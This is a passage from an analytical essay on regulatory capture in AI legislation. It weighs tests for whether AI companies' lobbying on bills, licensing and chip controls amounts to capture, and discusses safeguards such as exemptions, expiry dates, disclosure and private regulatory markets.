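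A revealing quotation does not prove capture either. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, and it was read out on the Senate floor. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected. Similarly, Ilya Sutskever's admission that OpenAI kept its models closed more for competitive reasons than for safety is good evidence of a motive, but not of what any legislature did.

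A company's sincerity does not make its preferred rule a good one. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term *cultural capture* for cases in which officials absorb an industry's view and then advance its agenda, believing they are serving the public. An executive who believes AI is dangerous is likely to spread that view more effectively than one who is pretending. The resulting rule may be bad even if the company's good intentions mean that it doesn't count as capture.

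Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. They doubt that even the evidence on the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that comes closest, fully meets it. Capture also has no agreed unit of measurement. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* asks whether one slightly weakened rule or one skipped inspection would be enough. Most people who use the word will never read the scholarship. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls capture a case study in how social science becomes "rhetorical weaponry suitable for political battle".

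### Four practical tests

A legislator who has to vote next month cannot wait for archival research. Some quicker tests can show which requests deserve suspicion, though none proves capture.

The most useful test of a capture charge is to offer the company a version of the rule that removes its advantage. If a large developer wants mandatory model testing, the legislature can exempt small developers or pay for their testing. A company that cares mainly about safety should still support most of the rule, while one that wanted a barrier to competitors will lose interest. The test is unfair if the exemption would let dangerous models through, because a sincere company would also object.

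Another test is to ask what the company gives up. This is weaker than it sounds because, as Hviid and Olczak showed, a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs as much as its competitors'. The evidence against capture is stronger if the company gives up something its competitors keep, or accepts what its own argument implies. In an interview, Thompson asked Clark about one such implication. Amodei had said in January that selling advanced Nvidia chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asked why American law should let private companies build AI when it does not let them build nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons all at once, and that the question is how to govern such factories. That answer is reasonable, but it commits Anthropic to accepting an inspector at its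 own company.

Another test is whether a company's views change with its position in the market. If a developer praised openness when it was behind but warns against it once it leads, it is reasonable to ask why. This test takes years, however, and people do change their minds for good reasons. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a quicker test, comparing what a company asks for in different places. Its example is OpenAI's lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act.

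The last test compares the final text with what the company asked for. A match is the strongest evidence of capture when the clause is unusual and nobody else wanted it, but very weak evidence if twenty other groups asked for the same thing. A mismatch does not clear the company, because it may have tried and failed.

The table applies the tests to four requests and, for comparison, to Nvidia's opposition to chip controls.

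| Request | Backs a version without its advantage? | What it gives up | Do its views follow its market position? | Does the final text match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: licensing, 2023 | Partly; wanted to go easy on start-ups but still make them comply | Would have needed a licence itself | Unclear; opposed prior approval in 2025, proposed certification in 2026 | No licensing law passed |
| Anthropic: SB 53 | Yes; the law spares smaller developers | Little; it already did much of what the law requires | No sign of it so far | Yes, but its share in the drafting is unknown |
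| Anthropic: draft federal bill, 2026 | Partly; promised to override fewer state rules | A court could block its models, but some state rules would disappear | Unknown | No law yet |
| Anthropic: chip controls | No such version exists | Goodwill of Nvidia, its supplier and investor | No change since at least early 2025 | Partly; its influence on the 2026 rules is unknown |
| Nvidia: looser chip controls | Unknown | A share of revenue from some sales to China | They have matched its sales interests throughout | Yes in January 2026, no in November |

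SB 53 looks the least like capture because it barely affects newcomers and Anthropic gains little from it. The draft federal bill looks more like capture because it would override so many state rules when no safety argument required that.

The most useful test is unavailable for chip controls. Of the parties in the table, Nvidia is the one whose position has most closely followed its commercial interest. That is ordinary lobbying and does not prove anything improper. But critics who treat Anthropic's interest in tighter controls as proof of capture should treat Nvidia's interest in looser controls the same way, and few do.

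Many of the unknowns are recorded in documents that somebody holds, such as the early drafts of SB 53, Anthropic's messages to congressional offices and BIS's file on Megaspeed. An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, could obtain the Megaspeed file. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed that inspectors general look for capture. Carpenter thinks this is a good start but worries that they are too busy.

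### Capture by strict rules and by weak ones

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf makes the fullest academic case that AI safety rules risk regulatory capture. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold most of the power. Surveys also show that 62 to 79 percent of the public supports regulation, which gives politicians a strong reason to pass some. Metcalf expects captured rules to entrench the leading companies, put up unjust barriers against smaller developers and harm the public. He reviews a few proposals for reducing the risk and finds them inadequate or underdeveloped.

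Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition emphasises fairness, whereas Carpenter and Moss ask whether policy has moved away from the public interest. A safety law might serve the public interest by saving many lives and still hand an undeserved windfall to the largest developer. The right response would then be to keep the law and tax the windfall, as Congress did with the makers of CFCs.

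His argument is a sound warning about what could happen. It is much less useful for deciding whether to support a given bill, because technical complexity and concentrated power also help companies that want no rule at all. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about weak or absent rules. Birhane and colleagues go further and describe the industry's influence over regulation and public debate as a growing threat to the rule of law.

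A weak safety rule can be worse than none. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for use in, say, hospitals. If the law places a weak safety duty mainly on the specialist, the two can end up investing less in safety than they would have with no law. Suppose that without a law the developer spends 6 on safety and the specialist 1. The law then makes the specialist spend 3, and the developer cuts its own spending to 2 because it knows the specialist must now deal with the problem, so the total drops from 7 to 5. A law that properly places duties on both can leave both better off.

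This is only a model, and its results depend on how the law divides the burden. But the experts in Wei and colleagues' study expected large developers to lobby for the division that leads to bad results in the model. Such a law would look like regulation, and a developer could claim credit for supporting it.

So a legislature has to guard against both kinds of capture at once, and a safeguard against one can make the other worse.

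### Safeguards in the text of the law

Dickinson would avoid the problem by passing as few AI-specific laws as possible. In his view, the general law on fraud, injury and contract already covers most of what AI can do, and AI companies cannot easily bend it to their advantage because it applies to everyone. This approach is attractive for ordinary harms but poorly suited to a catastrophe, because courts mostly award compensation afterwards and no developer could pay for a pandemic. The absence of rules may also result from corrosive capture.

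If a legislature does pass a law, exempting small companies is the simplest way to keep it from becoming a barrier to entry, but this sacrifices some safety. *Safety versus performance* presents a theoretical model in which companies lose reputation when their AI models behave unsafely. In it, a newcomer that faces less scrutiny than the dominant company can get away with more violations and enter the market with much less data. This helps competition, but the paper warns that it may start a race to the bottom on safety. A legislature can limit the damage by exempting small developers only from expensive duties, such as yearly audits. Illinois takes roughly this approach and still requires small developers to report serious incidents.

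Expiry dates force a legislature to review a law after seeing how it works. They also make favours harder to keep, because a company has to win the same argument every few years. But a company that dislikes the law only has to block its renewal, which is usually easier than getting it repealed. Expiry dates should therefore apply to the parts that companies like, such as preemption of state law, exemptions and protection from lawsuits, while the duties continue until repealed. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did the opposite when they dropped the three-year limit on its preemption of state laws.

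Legislators should also have to disclose any text that a company drafted for them. Disclosure would supply the evidence of industry action that accusers usually lack. Anthropic promised to change its draft bill only after Politico published it. Without the leak, a congressional office could have introduced the same clauses under a member's name.

Publicity can change votes. Moss and Carpenter cite research on the early twentieth century showing that members of Congress were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after investigative journalists had covered an issue. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after newspapers and television had reported on the contaminated neighbourhood of Love Canal. But a company can avoid disclosure by explaining what it wants by phone or passing its text through a trade association,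 and opponents can use the label "drafted by Anthropic" to defeat a good clause.

### Who checks the companies

Someone also has to check whether companies obey the law. To avoid the lenient reports seen in Gujarat's pollution audits, the government could license evaluators, assign them to developers and pay them from a common fund. This shifts the risk of bias to the agency that assigns them, which an administration could use to send a friendly evaluator to one company and a hostile one to its rival. Random assignment would prevent that if there are enough competent evaluators, but at first there may be only a handful.

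Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that the government set the results it wants, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the regulated industry would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to invent better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions to check how its AI is behaving. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies that write their own standards are not accountable to voters.

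This is the same Jack Clark whom Sacks attacked. He first published the idea with Gillian Hadfield in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so he did not devise it to suit the company. But a developer would rather choose among several regulators than face one it could not replace.

Ball proposes a voluntary version. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and certified developers could not be sued when a customer misuses their models. A small company could stay out and lose only that protection. But someone injured in an attack planned with a certified model could not recover damages from its developer, even if better safeguards would have prevented the attack.

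Competition between regulators can reduce capture or encourage it. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing oversight among several regulators makes secret deals harder, because no single regulator has all the information. But when companies can choose their regulator, they tend to choose the most lenient. Carpenter and Moss describe banks choosing their markets or legal form to fall under the least rigorous agency. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by auditing private regulators against government targets. Ball's proposal also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

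How the government pays private regulators can strongly affect whether they inspect carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies see how carefully their regulator works before deciding whether to be safe. Suppose careful inspection costs a regulator 1 for each company, while careless inspection costs nothing and finds nothing. If the government pays only a bounty of 3 for each unsafe company caught, a careful regulator may deter its companies from being unsafe, catch none and lose 1 for each company it inspects. A careless regulator loses nothing, so regulators stop inspecting carefully and the companies become unsafe again.

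Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator except when it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have found. In the example, the careful regulator then earns 3 − 1 = 2, while the careless one earns nothing because its companies cut corners and it fails to notice. They find that when the risks are uncertain, such a market balances safety against excessive regulation better than direct government control does. But it may still slow companies down needlessly if the danger turns out to be small. The scheme works only if the government has its own inspectors who can discover what a private regulator missed.

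Nearly every safeguard depends on officials who understand the technology. Moss and Carpenter report that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared agencies that had resisted industry pressure to different degrees. The Food and Drug Administration and two other public health agencies had built their own scientific expertise, which gave them authority and some independence. The bureau that regulates gun dealers had much less of either. The political scientist Nolan McCarty recommends training and career paths for regulators that do not run through the industry they oversee.

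Agencies will find it difficult to attract technical staff in AI, where companies pay far more than any government and have the best models to work on. Outside academics can help, and Kwak suggests putting them on advisory boards and appointing official "devil's advocates" inside the agency. But Carpenter warns that universities increasingly depend on corporate money too. Companies that want weak oversight can also attack an agency's budget, which attracts less attention than attacking its powers. A fee on each frontier model, like the one Roosevelt wanted on each animal the meatpackers slaughtered, would protect technical staff from such cuts. However, an agency that depends on these fees has a reason to want companies to keep releasing models.
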